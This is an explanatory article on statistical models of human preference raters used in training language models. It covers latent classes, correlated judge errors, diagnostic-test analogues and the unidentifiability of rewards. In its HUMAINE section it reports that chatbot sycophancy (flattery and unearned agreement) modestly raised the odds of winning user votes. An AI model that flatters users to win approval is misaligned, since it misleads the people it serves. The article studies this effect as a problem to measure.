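They tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each. A reward function made the attentive choices. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with Direct Preference Optimization, either on all the labels or only on those from the users who seemed most attentive. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat those of the original model.

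| Models compared | μ | All users | Filtered by estimated attentiveness | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and itself | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering had no effect when both answers came from the same model, because attentive and careless users then both pick A half the time. In the other two cases, it achieved more than half of the possible gain.

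The simulated users differed only in attentiveness, so the experiment could not show what happens when users also differ in taste. As with the reliability models, someone who reads every answer closely but likes B's brevity as often as A's thoroughness would look careless and be removed from the training data. The same would happen to someone who mostly asks about a subject on which A and B are equally good. Cai and Li acknowledge the second problem and suggest grouping the prompts by topic.

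### One label per rater

Assigning people to classes normally takes several labels from each person. If each rater gives only one, the classes may be impossible to find however many raters there are. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this with two groups of equal size whose weights on the features of an answer are exact negatives of each other. Like the opposed camps in the earlier example, these groups produce the same pooled labels as indifferent raters.

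Asking each rater to pick the best of three answers removes the ambiguity. Suppose the answers differ only in length, with length scores of 1, 0 and −1. Half the raters give length a weight of 2 and the other half give it −2. With more than two options, the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry formula makes the chance of choosing an answer proportional to e raised to its reward.

| Population | Longest | Middle | Shortest |
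|---|---|---|---|
| Half like length, half dislike it | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Everyone is indifferent | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The middle answer is nobody's favourite in the divided population, so raters there choose it far less often than indifferent raters would. Comparisons between two answers do not reveal this difference.

Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a general theorem that economists published in 2012. If there are unlimited raters and each chooses once from three or more options, their choices are enough to determine the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires that reward be a weighted sum of known features and that those features vary enough between answers. Each rater's weights must also be unrelated to the answers they see, and very large weights must be rare.

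The paper's abstract states the negative result for any finite number of two-way comparisons per rater, but the proof covers only one comparison per rater. Two labels from the same rater are enough to tell groups with opposed preferences from indifferent raters, as the calculation from Shirali and colleagues showed. Chidambaram and colleagues note that a rater's weights can be identified from many varied two-way comparisons. The number needed grows with the number of weights, so this is impractical for a large reward function. Three-way choices are therefore most useful when each rater contributes very few labels.

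### Training a model for each class

The same paper combines latent classes with Direct Preference Optimization in an algorithm called EM-DPO.

1. Make one copy of the starting language model for each class. Group the raters roughly with an ordinary clustering algorithm, since identical copies trained on identical data would never grow apart.
2. In the E-step, use Bayes' rule to calculate each rater's probability of belonging to each class. The reward that a class gives an answer depends on how much likelier its copy is to write that answer than the starting model was.
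3. In the M-step, set each class's share to the average of these probabilities. Train each copy on all the labels, weighting every rater's labels by the probability that the rater belongs to that class.
4. Repeat from step 2. Chidambaram and colleagues used five rounds.

The first test used simulated raters, each with one of three personalities, who chose between phrases such as "act wild and crazy". Two of the personalities were exact opposites, and each belonged to 30% of the raters. Every rater gave only one label. The table shows how often the best copy for each personality matched that personality's choices.

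| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Trained on known personalities | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

With three options, the algorithm did better on the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but it still did far worse than training that used the true personalities. The theorem assumes unlimited raters, so it doesn't show how well an algorithm will do with a limited number. Chidambaram and colleagues chose four classes because that number worked best on validation data, although they had built the dataset from three personalities.

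A second test used 1,500 simulated users based on opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, each making 32 two-way choices. EM-DPO was more accurate than a single model for Britain (71.0% against 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7% against 75.4%), but less accurate for Indonesia (71.5% against 73.2%) and Mexico (74.7% against 75.4%). The EM-DPO figures also assume that someone picks the best copy for each country, which requires knowing where a user comes from.

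A developer who wants one chatbot for everyone has to combine the copies. Chidambaram and colleagues do this by minimising the largest *regret*, which is how much reward a class loses compared with having its own model. In the opinion-poll test, the largest regret was 1.73, versus 3.18 for a single model trained in the standard way. This rule is attractive if the classes are groups of people with different values. But if the members of one class are judging by length as a shortcut, the rule can make the chatbot accommodate their mistake even when most raters don't share it.

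### Ignoring accuracy or caring little about it

A developer might want to test directly whether some raters ignore accuracy. Choice modellers have long studied whether people ignore prices, and they call ignoring an attribute *attribute non-attendance*. Their standard method is a latent class model in which each attribute has a weight of zero for some people and a single estimated weight for everyone else. They take the estimated share of people with a zero weight as the share who ignore that attribute.

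Hess and colleagues argue that this method exaggerates how many people ignore an attribute. People who care a little about the attribute have to go into one of the two classes, and the class with zero weight may fit them better. They compared the standard method with a model in which the nonzero weights vary continuously from person to person. They used surveys of 368 rail and bus commuters, 996 rail commuters and 915 airline customers, all of whom chose repeatedly between three travel options.

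| Survey and attribute | Estimated to ignore it, standard method | With varying weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rail and bus: fare | 44% | 0% |
| Rail and bus: crowding | 79% | 0% |
| Rail: fare | 39% | 16% |
| Rail: free wi-fi | 94% | 80% |
| Airline: fare | 25% | 9% |
| Airline: refunds | 81% | 72% |

In the first survey, the researchers also fitted a model with two classes without fixing the fare weight at zero in either one. About half of the commuters then had a fare weight of −11.7, and the rest had a weight of −0.8, which was still clearly different from zero. The people who had seemed to ignore fares did care about them, but much less than the others did. The figures in the right-hand column depend on the assumed shape of the distribution of weights, so they aren't exact counts of people who ignore an attribute either.

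The difference between giving accuracy a small weight and ignoring it matters for preference labels. If two answers differ only in accuracy, by 1, a rater who gives accuracy a weight of 0.3 picks the better one 57% of the time, and a rater who ignores accuracy picks it 50% of the time. The two raters are hard to tell apart from a few dozen such labels. If the answers differ by 10, the first rater picks the better one 95% of the time and the second still picks it 50% of the time. A developer who puts both raters in an "ignores accuracy" class would throw away the first rater's labels on glaring errors, which are nearly always right.

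Even raters who say they ignore an attribute may do so for different reasons. Alemu, Mørkbak and colleagues (2013), in *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, asked survey respondents why they had ignored attributes. They concluded from the replies that it is inappropriate to treat ignored attributes as having no effect, as researchers usually do.

### Strict rules and strong preferences

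Classes can also follow different rules, rather than the same formula with different weights. Hess, Stathopoulos and Daly (2011), in *Allowing for heterogeneous decision rules in discrete choice models*, tried this on 1,676 Danish drivers, each of whom chose eight times between a faster trip and a cheaper one. Almost 14% always took the cheaper trip and 6% always took the faster one. Their model has one class of drivers who always minimise cost, another who always minimise time, and a third who trade cost against time.

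When everyone in the third class had the same weights, the two strict classes contained 19% of the drivers, which is the share who never varied their choice. When the weights in the third class could differ between drivers, the strict classes shrank to just under 10%. Many of the drivers who seemed to follow a rule could equally have had strong preferences and never seen an alternative good enough to change their choice.

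The reverse confusion also occurred when the model lacked the strict classes, because it then explained the most consistent drivers by giving them extreme weights. The estimated value of an hour's travel time had a standard deviation of 268 Danish kroner across drivers without the strict classes, and 126 kroner with them. According to this model, part of the apparent variation in tastes was a difference in rules.

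Letting the weights vary improved the simplest model's log-likelihood by 1,565 points, but then adding the strict classes improved it by only 10 more, so the data were weak evidence about which drivers were following a rule. It would be similarly hard to tell whether a rater who always picks the longer answer is following a rule rather than just valuing length highly. Only pairs in which the longer answer is much worse could show the difference, and a rater who values length enough might still pick the longer answer in those.

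### Differences in taste and differences in noise

Suppose three raters give accuracy and length the weights in this table.

| Rater | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 |
| Carl | 1 | 2 |

Carl's tastes differ from Ana's, since he cares more about length than accuracy. Ben makes the same trade-offs as Ana but chooses more consistently. As in the Boltzmann-rational model, we cannot tell from his choices whether he cares more than she does or makes fewer errors.

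Giving each person a random noise level as well as random weights does not separate taste from noise, although some choice modellers hoped it would. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, show why. Differences in noise multiply all of a person's weights by the same factor, so people with large weights on one attribute tend to have large weights on the others too. A model with correlated weights can produce the same pattern without any differences in noise.

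They demonstrated this with 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark between faster and cheaper routes. In one model, the weights on time and cost were correlated and everyone had the same noise level. In the other, the two weights were independent and each person had their own noise level. Both models had five parameters, and their log-likelihoods were −9,326.70 and −9,326.45. Hess and Rose explain that the models are formally equivalent and that the small difference comes from simulation error. Yet an analyst would report large differences in noise from the second model and only differences in taste from the first.

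Other versions with a noise term fitted much better than the models without one. Hess and Rose attribute these gains to the greater flexibility of the combined distribution, whereas earlier researchers had taken such gains as proof of differences in noise. They suggest instead explaining noise through a measurable feature of the person or task, which for raters might be the time spent on each label.

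A latent class model of raters has the same limitation. If it places Ana and Ben in separate classes, a developer who averages the two reward functions gives Ben's class twice the influence of Ana's, even if the only difference between them is that Ben is more careful.

### Judgement patterns in HUMAINE

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports a search for such structure among many real users. Prolific sells access to study participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that human judgements are valuable and that researchers should measure the people who make them. It also keeps the conversations private, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

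In the study, each participant talks to two anonymous chatbots about a topic of their choice. They then compare the chatbots on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and ethics, and pick an overall winner. The run that ended in June 2026 covered 51 models and 23,707 people in the UK and the US, who cast 50,769 votes, not counting ties.

Latent preference classes did not improve Prolific's predictions of which of two conversations a rater would prefer. Using features of the conversations, such as length, hedging, sycophancy and quality scores from a language model, Prolific reached an accuracy of about 66%. Having a language model read both conversations and judge them side by side changed accuracy by about one point, even when the model could see the rater's past reasoning. Prolific also tested features that a language model proposed after seeing people's choices. When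 Prolific scored these features without knowing which conversation had won, they made the predictions 1.4 points worse.

This last result is not very surprising, because classes do little to predict the votes of new people, as the 38% example showed, and they help with known people only if there are enough earlier votes. The participants averaged about two decisive votes each. Prolific gives no details of its mixture models, so the result doesn't rule out classes that would emerge from longer voting histories.

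The 66% ceiling also doesn't show how much of the remainder is random. Prolific says the remainder could be real signal that the features miss or people's own inconsistency, and plans to have participants repeat the same comparisons to find out. It also notes that a single factor explains 65% of the variation in participants' five ratings, and thinks the match with 66% is probably no coincidence. But a share of variance and a rate of correct predictions are different quantities, with no general reason to be equal.

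Prolific found stable patterns when it looked at how people's ratings related to each other instead of which chatbot they chose. It sorted 48,864 votes into three families.

| Family | Share of votes | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep | About 42% | The winner was better on nearly everything and worse on nothing |
| Focus | About 41% | The winner was better on some dimensions and tied on the rest |
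| Flip | About 17% | The winner was worse on at least one dimension |

A finer division gave about 15 patterns. Among the 9,681 people with at least two comparisons, those who showed a pattern once were 2.7 times as likely as chance to show it again, including with different chatbots and topics. Prolific also grouped the 2,386 people with at least five comparisons into five types. People in the largest type, about 40%, usually decided on a few dimensions, and those in the next largest, about 27%, mostly gave sweeps. Age, country, education and ethnicity explained only about 1% of the differences in how people judged.

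Prolific notes that these patterns come from the ratings themselves, so they describe a vote after the fact and cannot predict it. They may also partly reflect how people fill in a form. A participant who thinks one chatbot is better in every way produces a sweep, but so does one who ticks the same name five times to finish quickly. Both would repeat the pattern from one session to the next. A person's history did help predict whether they would name a winner or call a tie.

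The study's estimate of the reward for sycophancy depends on whether the model accounts for each chatbot's overall strength. Prolific had a language model score each conversation for sycophancy, meaning flattery and unearned agreement. Across all votes, an advantage of one standard deviation in sycophancy multiplied the odds of winning by 1.33. When Prolific added a Bradley–Terry strength for each chatbot to account for which were better overall, the figure fell to 1.12. In an otherwise even contest, these figures correspond to winning 57% and 53% of the time. The corresponding figures for achieving the user's goal were 1.49 and 1.28. Longer answers had a slight disadvantage with or without this adjustment.

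The drop from 1.33 in the pooled data to 1.12 within models suggests that chatbots with higher sycophancy scores tended to be the ones people preferred overall, perhaps for other reasons. Prolific attributes about 60% of the pooled effect to weak chatbots that happen to be sycophantic. That seems backwards, because if sycophantic chatbots were generally weak, they would lose more often, and the pooled figure would be lower than the within-model figure.

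Prolific regards the remaining effect as pollution that developers should keep out of training, partly because sycophancy barely correlates with achieving the user's goal (0.04). This shows that flattery and usefulness are separate qualities, but voters may simply enjoy agreement, so their votes weren't necessarily mistakes.

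## What do rater models recover when raters share the same error?

If most raters reward flattery, as the HUMAINE votes might suggest, then comparing their labels with one another won't reveal it. Their shared habit will look like agreement about quality. Most rater models read it that way because they assume *conditional independence*, which means that once the true answer is fixed, one rater's mistakes carry no information about another's. If z is the true answer and y₁ to y_J are the labels of J raters, then

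P(y₁, …, y_J | z) = P(y₁ | z) · … · P(y_J | z).

The Dawid–Skene model and AGORA both assume that raters agree more often than they would by chance only because they are all responding to the truth. Both therefore treat whatever the raters have in common as the truth.

### Three raters who pick the longer answer

Suppose length is unrelated to quality, and three raters each independently pick the longer answer 80% of the time. The longer answer is better in half the pairs, so each rater is right 50% of the time. Any two raters agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. The Dawid–Skene equation for agreement then gives (2η − 1)² = 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36, so the estimated accuracy of each rater, η, is 80%.

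The model has found a real pattern, since the three raters' labels are independent once we know which answer is longer, but it treats "longer" as "better". When all three raters pick the same answer, the model puts the odds that this answer is better at 0.8³ to 0.2³, or 64 to 1, which is a confidence of 98.5%. The raters agree unanimously on 52% of pairs, and the answer they pick is the better one in half of those.

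Adding raters of the same kind makes the model more confident without making it more accurate. The table shows how often a majority picks the longer answer and how often that majority is right.

| Raters | Majority picks the longer answer | Right, if longer is better in 50% of pairs | Right, if longer is better in 40% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 44% |
| 3 | 90% | 50% | 42% |
| 9 | 98% | 50% | 40% |

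With three or nine raters, the second column also shows the model's average confidence in its verdicts. Adding raters cancels out only the differences between them, which here are the occasional choices of the shorter answer. If longer answers are usually worse, those choices raised accuracy, so it falls as they cancel out.

No test of fit would expose the mistake, because the model describes these labels perfectly however many raters there are.

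An error shared by only two raters can also distort the model's estimates. Suppose three raters are each right 70% of the time, but the second always gives the same label as the first, while the third errs independently. The first two agree on every pair, and each agrees with the third on 58% of pairs. The same equations then give the first two an accuracy of 100% and the third an accuracy of 58%. As a result, the model always outputs the label the first two share and gives no weight to the third rater's label.

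### The hidden class and the true class

Medical researchers face this problem when they evaluate tests for a disease that has no *gold standard*, a reference test accurate enough to treat as the truth. They use the same models, with tests in place of raters and patients in place of pairs of answers. Tests may share errors because they "measure the same biomarker" or because mild cases are hard for all of them to detect, as *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains.

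Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, distinguishes the hidden class that a model constructs from the true class that researchers care about. Suppose that test results depend on a person's true condition only through the hidden class. A test's true rate of false alarms is then

(1 − p) · α + p · (1 − β),

where α and β are the rates of false alarms and missed cases according to the model, and p is the share of healthy people in the hidden class that the model calls "ill". If the test does better than guessing within the model, 1 − β is larger than α, so the true rate can't be lower than the model's estimate. The same reasoning applies to missed cases. In the example of the three raters, α and β are both 0.2 and p is ½, which gives the true error rate of 50%.

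Spencer checks this against data on three hearing tests, which 666 people took along with a gold-standard test.

| Test | False alarms, model | False alarms, true | Missed cases, model | Missed cases, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 40.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 31.2% | 53.7% | 10.2% | 24.9% |

The model also put the share of people with impaired hearing at 54%, when it was 42%.

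A second example is closer to the case of raters. Researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates whether they had ever received a D or an F, using three wordings of the question, and compared the replies with the university's records. For the first wording, the model estimated that 2.1% of people with such a grade had failed to report it, but the true figure was 26.2%. For the third, it estimated 1.2%, and the true figure was 25.0%. Its estimates were nearly right for the opposite error, reporting a bad grade that never happened. Presumably people who had forgotten or were hiding a bad grade failed to report it under every wording, so their replies agreed and the model classified them as never having received one.

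With three tests, researchers can't check whether the tests' errors are independent. Three yes-or-no results form eight possible patterns, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. The model has seven parameters to fit (two error rates per test and the share of people who are ill), so no numbers are left to test the assumption. Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, derived the formulas that turn the associations between three tests into error rates, and concluded that the formulas "clearly have no basis" when independence fails.

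### Models that fit equally well

With more tests, researchers can replace the assumption of independence with some form of dependence and compare the fit. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that a model that assumes the wrong form of dependence can give biased estimates of the tests' accuracy and of how common the disease is. They also showed that with few tests, comparing likelihoods may not reveal which form is right. They used asymptotic calculations, which describe what happens with unlimited patients, along with simulations and an analysis of real data.

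Their argument involves two plausible forms of dependence between tests. In the *random-effects model*, every patient has a hidden severity that shifts the chance of a positive result on all tests. The *finite mixture model*, which Albert and Dodd proposed, assumes that some patients are so clearly ill or healthy that every test gets them right, while the tests err independently on everyone else. A test's *sensitivity* is the share of all ill patients it detects. If a share η of ill patients are clear cases and the test detects a share w of the others, its sensitivity is η + (1 − η)w. For raters, the corresponding question is whether pairs of answers vary smoothly in difficulty or divide into obvious and hard ones.

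Erosheva and Joutard, in *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, evaluated these models on simulated data from six tests and 4,000 patients. Each test had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a *specificity* (the share of healthy patients it clears) of 0.95. The table gives the results for data generated by the random-effects model. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit.

| Model | Log-likelihood | Sensitivity | Specificity |
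|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | −5,283.4 | 0.868 | 0.973 |
| Random effects | −5,062.6 | 0.938 | 0.955 |
| Finite mixture | −5,064.2 | 0.876 | 0.970 |
| True values | | 0.900 | 0.950 |

The fit rules out independent errors, but the other two models fit almost equally well, even though one estimates that a test misses 6% of ill patients and the other 12%. The true figure is 10%. The model that generated the data fitted slightly better, but its estimate of 6% was further from the true figure. This is a single simulated dataset, and the random-effects model estimated specificity more accurately.

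The two models disagreed similarly on real results from 4,583 women who had each taken six tests for chlamydia. The estimated sensitivity of one test was 0.64 under the random-effects model and 0.75 under the finite mixture model. One measure of fit was almost identical for the two (48.6 and 48.7), although another was better for the random-effects model. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of studies of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, telling the two forms of dependence apart is typically very difficult with ten or fewer tests. Few preference datasets have more than ten raters per pair.

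The assumption that errors are independent is sometimes fair. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* compared laboratory techniques for reading one genetic variant and found no convincing evidence that their errors were correlated. But those techniques can fail for different physical reasons, whereas raters all read the same two answers and may be misled in the same way.

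Albert and Dodd later studied what happens when researchers know the true condition of some patients. According to a summary from the National Institutes of Health, when researchers knew it for even a small percentage of patients, the estimates changed little with the assumed form of dependence.

### Nine language models, two votes

Developers often have several language models judge the same answers, in the hope that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far this is true for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. With k judges and an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes that would vary as much as the panel's average is

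k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average correlation between judges in the main test was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. An unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Three of the four datasets concern reasoning about sentences, such as whether one sentence implies another. Their reference answer for each question is the majority view of 100 people. The fourth, RewardBench, asks which of two chatbot answers is better and has fixed correct choices. Kohli also simulated how accurate a majority vote would be if each judge kept its own error rates but erred independently.

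| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge | Majority vote if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. On the items that all nine got wrong, half of the confusions came from labeling something a contradiction when people did not.

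Using judges from different companies barely helped. Models from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than models from different families, and the highest correlation was between Claude and Gemini (0.60). Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Kohli cites earlier work by Kim and colleagues, who compared more than 350 language models and found that on some benchmarks they agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time.

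Some of what Kohli counts as error may be reasonable disagreement. A third of the items were the ones that most divided the 100 people, and a judge who sides with a large minority on those items is not clearly mistaken. However, the panel still amounted to only 2.67 votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, and RewardBench does not depend on majority human opinion. All nine models are from 2024 or 2025, so newer judges may behave differently.

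The Dawid–Skene model did worse than a majority vote on MNLI (70.7%) and slightly better on AlphaNLI (89.5%). On SNLI, giving all the weight to the best judge would close almost half of the gap between the majority vote and the independent prediction, so Kohli's conclusion that no weighting of the judges can overcome their correlation is too strong. But it is hard to know which judge is best, and agreement with the other judges is a poor guide when they share errors.

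The number of effective votes measures only how much judges repeat one another. The formula gives 1.7 votes to the three raters who like long answers, even though their labels contain no information about quality. Their error correlation is 0.36, close to that of the nine judges.

### Models that allow shared errors

A model can allow for dependence by including a term for each pair of raters who might make the same mistakes, so that their agreement gets less weight. *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records* did this for four algorithms that look for pneumonia in hospital records, linking the one that relied on diagnosis codes with two others. Ideally, researchers choose these links in advance, based on how the raters work. For language models acting as judges, Ahn cites a 2026 method by Balasubramanian and colleagues that describes agreement between judges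 with *Ising models*, which physicists developed to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet line up.

Another approach looks for several hidden causes that affect all the judges. CARE, by Zhao and colleagues, splits the table of ratings into a few common factors and a few remaining links between particular judges. One factor might be quality and another length. Kohli reports that CARE reduced the error of the combined ratings by up to 25%, but doubts that such methods can do much when nearly all judges share the same errors.

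Even if a model separates two factors, deciding which one is quality requires outside knowledge, such as the fact that one of them closely follows word count. If raters respond only to length, a model that allows for ten factors will still recover only length.

### When consensus is the objective

In some studies, researchers want the shared answer. Anthropologists who ask villagers which plants are edible or which illnesses are contagious may want to know what the community believes, whether or not it is true. Romney, Weller and Batchelder built a model for this purpose in *Culture as Consensus* (1986). Han and colleagues note that researchers in this area, known as *cultural consensus theory*, developed rating models independently of medicine.

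The theory gives each person a *competence* D, the chance that they know their culture's answer to a question. Otherwise they guess. On yes-or-no questions, someone with competence D gives the culture's answer with probability (1 + D)/2, and if two people answer independently,

2 · P(agree) − 1 = D₁D₂.

This is the Dawid–Skene equation for agreement again, with D in place of 2η − 1. The three raters who like long answers each have a competence of 0.6, and the culture's answer is the longer one. This correctly describes how this group judges answers.

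The theory also includes a test of whether people share one culture. If they do, a single factor should account for most of the agreement between them, and nobody should have a clearly negative competence. By convention, the first factor should be at least three times as large as the second. Romney and colleagues applied the test to women in a Guatemalan city, who largely agreed about which illnesses were contagious but much less about which ones called for "hot" or "cold" remedies. Developers who want labels to serve as evidence of what a community thinks, one of the roles Coyne describes, could use this test to check whether they have pooled two communities with different standards.

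A consensus among raters may not be the community's standard. Raters who all pick longer answers because they lack time to check the facts share a habit that they might reject if someone stated it as a rule. The theory recovers how the group answers the question, whatever the reason.

### Letting an informed minority win

If some raters know better than the majority, the *surprisingly popular* method can identify their answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed it in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people rejected it.

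The best-known example of the method is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most people to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted, and the method selects it.

The same could work for an answer with a hidden error. Suppose that in a certain kind of pair the longer answer is better 80% of the time, and 95% of raters then choose it. In the other 20% of pairs, the longer answer contains an error that is easy to miss, and 70% of raters still choose it. Raters know these figures from experience but don't know whether a given pair belongs to the 80% or the 20%. By Bayes' rule, raters who choose the longer answer give it an 84% chance of being better and predict that 91% of raters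 will choose it. Those who choose the shorter answer give the longer one a 40% chance of being better and predict that 80% of raters will choose it.

If the pair contains the error, 70% choose the longer answer, and the average prediction is 0.7 × 91% + 0.3 × 80% = 88%. The shorter answer wins because it gets 30% of the votes, more than the 12% raters predicted on average. Every prediction lies between 70% and 95% because it is an average of the two, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each case is. The actual share is therefore below every prediction if the longer answer is worse and above every prediction if it is better.

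Prelec and colleagues tested the method on US state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote.

The argument requires votes to depend at least slightly on the truth, so it fails when every rater shares a misconception and no informed minority exists. The three raters in the first example pick the longer answer 80% of the time whether or not it is better. Well-informed predictions of their votes would also be 80%, so neither answer would be surprisingly popular.

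The method also requires raters to predict the vote accurately, but people often overestimate how many others share their opinion. Suppose two answers differ only in style. The 70% of raters who prefer the longer one predict that 85% will choose it, and the other 30% predict 60%. The average prediction is 77.5%, which is higher than the actual 70%, so the method declares the shorter answer correct even though neither is more correct than the other. Developers would therefore have to decide beforehand which questions have a right answer. They would also need enough labels on each pair to compare the vote with the predictions, and many preference datasets have only one label per pair.

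## Can choices alone separate what people want from how they err?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a complete record of what someone would do in every situation is compatible with any objective. So where comparing raters with one another fails, observing one rater in more situations can't, on its own, separate what they want from how they err. To rule objectives out, developers have to assume something about how people get from what they want to what they do.

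### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two parts. The reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation. The *planner* p turns a reward function into a *policy*, a rule for what the person does in each situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and shortcuts, so a rater model is a planner for the task of labelling. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if

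p(R) = π.

The observer already knows π perfectly and only has to split it into p and R.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Every compatible pair of planner and reward function predicts the person's behaviour perfectly, so predictive accuracy cannot help choose between the pairs.

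When researchers don't know a person's planner, the process that turns their objectives into choices, the resulting ambiguity is worse than the familiar kinds. It is harmful, and observing the person in more situations doesn't resolve it. Among the familiar kinds, a constant added to every reward is harmless, and if the ambiguity comes from observing an ideal decision maker in too few situations, researchers can observe more.

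The possible loss of reward is large. The *regret* of a behaviour is the difference between the highest reward possible and the reward it earns. Suppose that under R, an AI system's behaviour earns V, the best possible behaviour earns M and the worst earns m. The system's regret is M − V if R is the true reward function and V − m if −R is. These add up to M − m, the largest regret possible under R, so at least one of them is half that amount or more. An observer who cannot rule out either R or −R therefore cannot guarantee a regret below half the maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version of this result from a 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues.

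### Three degenerate pairs

Three compatible pairs exist for any policy, and none is a believable account of a person.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The person wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person wants exactly what they do |
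| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person always does what they least want |

The third pair is the reverse of the second, and every other pair compatible with the choices also has a reverse. Models of rater reliability have the same ambiguity, which researchers resolve by assuming that most raters are cooperative.

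The argument also applies to preference labels if the planner returns the probability of each choice instead of a fixed action. The earlier rater, for example, picks the first answer with probability σ(2a + l), where a and l are that answer's advantages in accuracy and length. The value model and the shortcut model, in the first two rows below, are two of many explanations that give the same prediction for the pair with a = −0.4 and l = 1.

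| What the rater values | Difference in reward | How the rater chooses | Chance of picking the first | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and length | 2a + l = 0.2 | Follows the reward | 55% | The first |
| Accuracy | 2a = −0.8 | Adds l | 55% | The second |
| Brevity | −l = −1 | Adds 2a + 2l | 55% | The second |
| Nothing | 0 | Adds 2a + l | 55% | Neither |
| Inaccuracy and brevity | −2a − l = −0.2 | Reverses the reward | 55% | The second |

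Fitting the plain Bradley–Terry model gives the first row, which is a noisy version of the greedy pair. Let the reward for giving a label be the logarithm of the probability that the rater gives it. A planner that picks each label with probability proportional to e raised to its reward then reproduces the rater's choices exactly, and the two labels' rewards differ by 2a + l. So a developer who fits this model counts everything raters systematically do as something they want.

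### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Applying the planner to the reward function turns any compatible pair into the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into a degenerate pair. If (p, R) is the simplest compatible pair, then

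K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is the length of the extra code. Reversing a pair also takes little code, so K(−p, −R) differs from K(p, R) by at most c.

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. The difference between any two languages is bounded by a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and someone could invent a language that expresses the true pair in one character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, which they define as those where these conversions never add more than c to a pair's complexity. The proof depends heavily on this definition. The requirement is mild, since finding the largest number in a list takes only a few lines in ordinary languages, but how small c should be is a matter of intuition.

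| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any policy, given some planner | Theorem |
| The degenerate pairs are among the simplest compatible pairs | Proved for "reasonable" languages |
| The true pair and its reverse are about equally simple | Proved for "reasonable" languages |
| The true pair is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones | Conjecture |

The arguments for the conjecture are informal. A true account of someone's biases would contain a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures disagree about what is rational, so any particular account involves many choices that behaviour doesn't settle. Thinkers have also looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without success.

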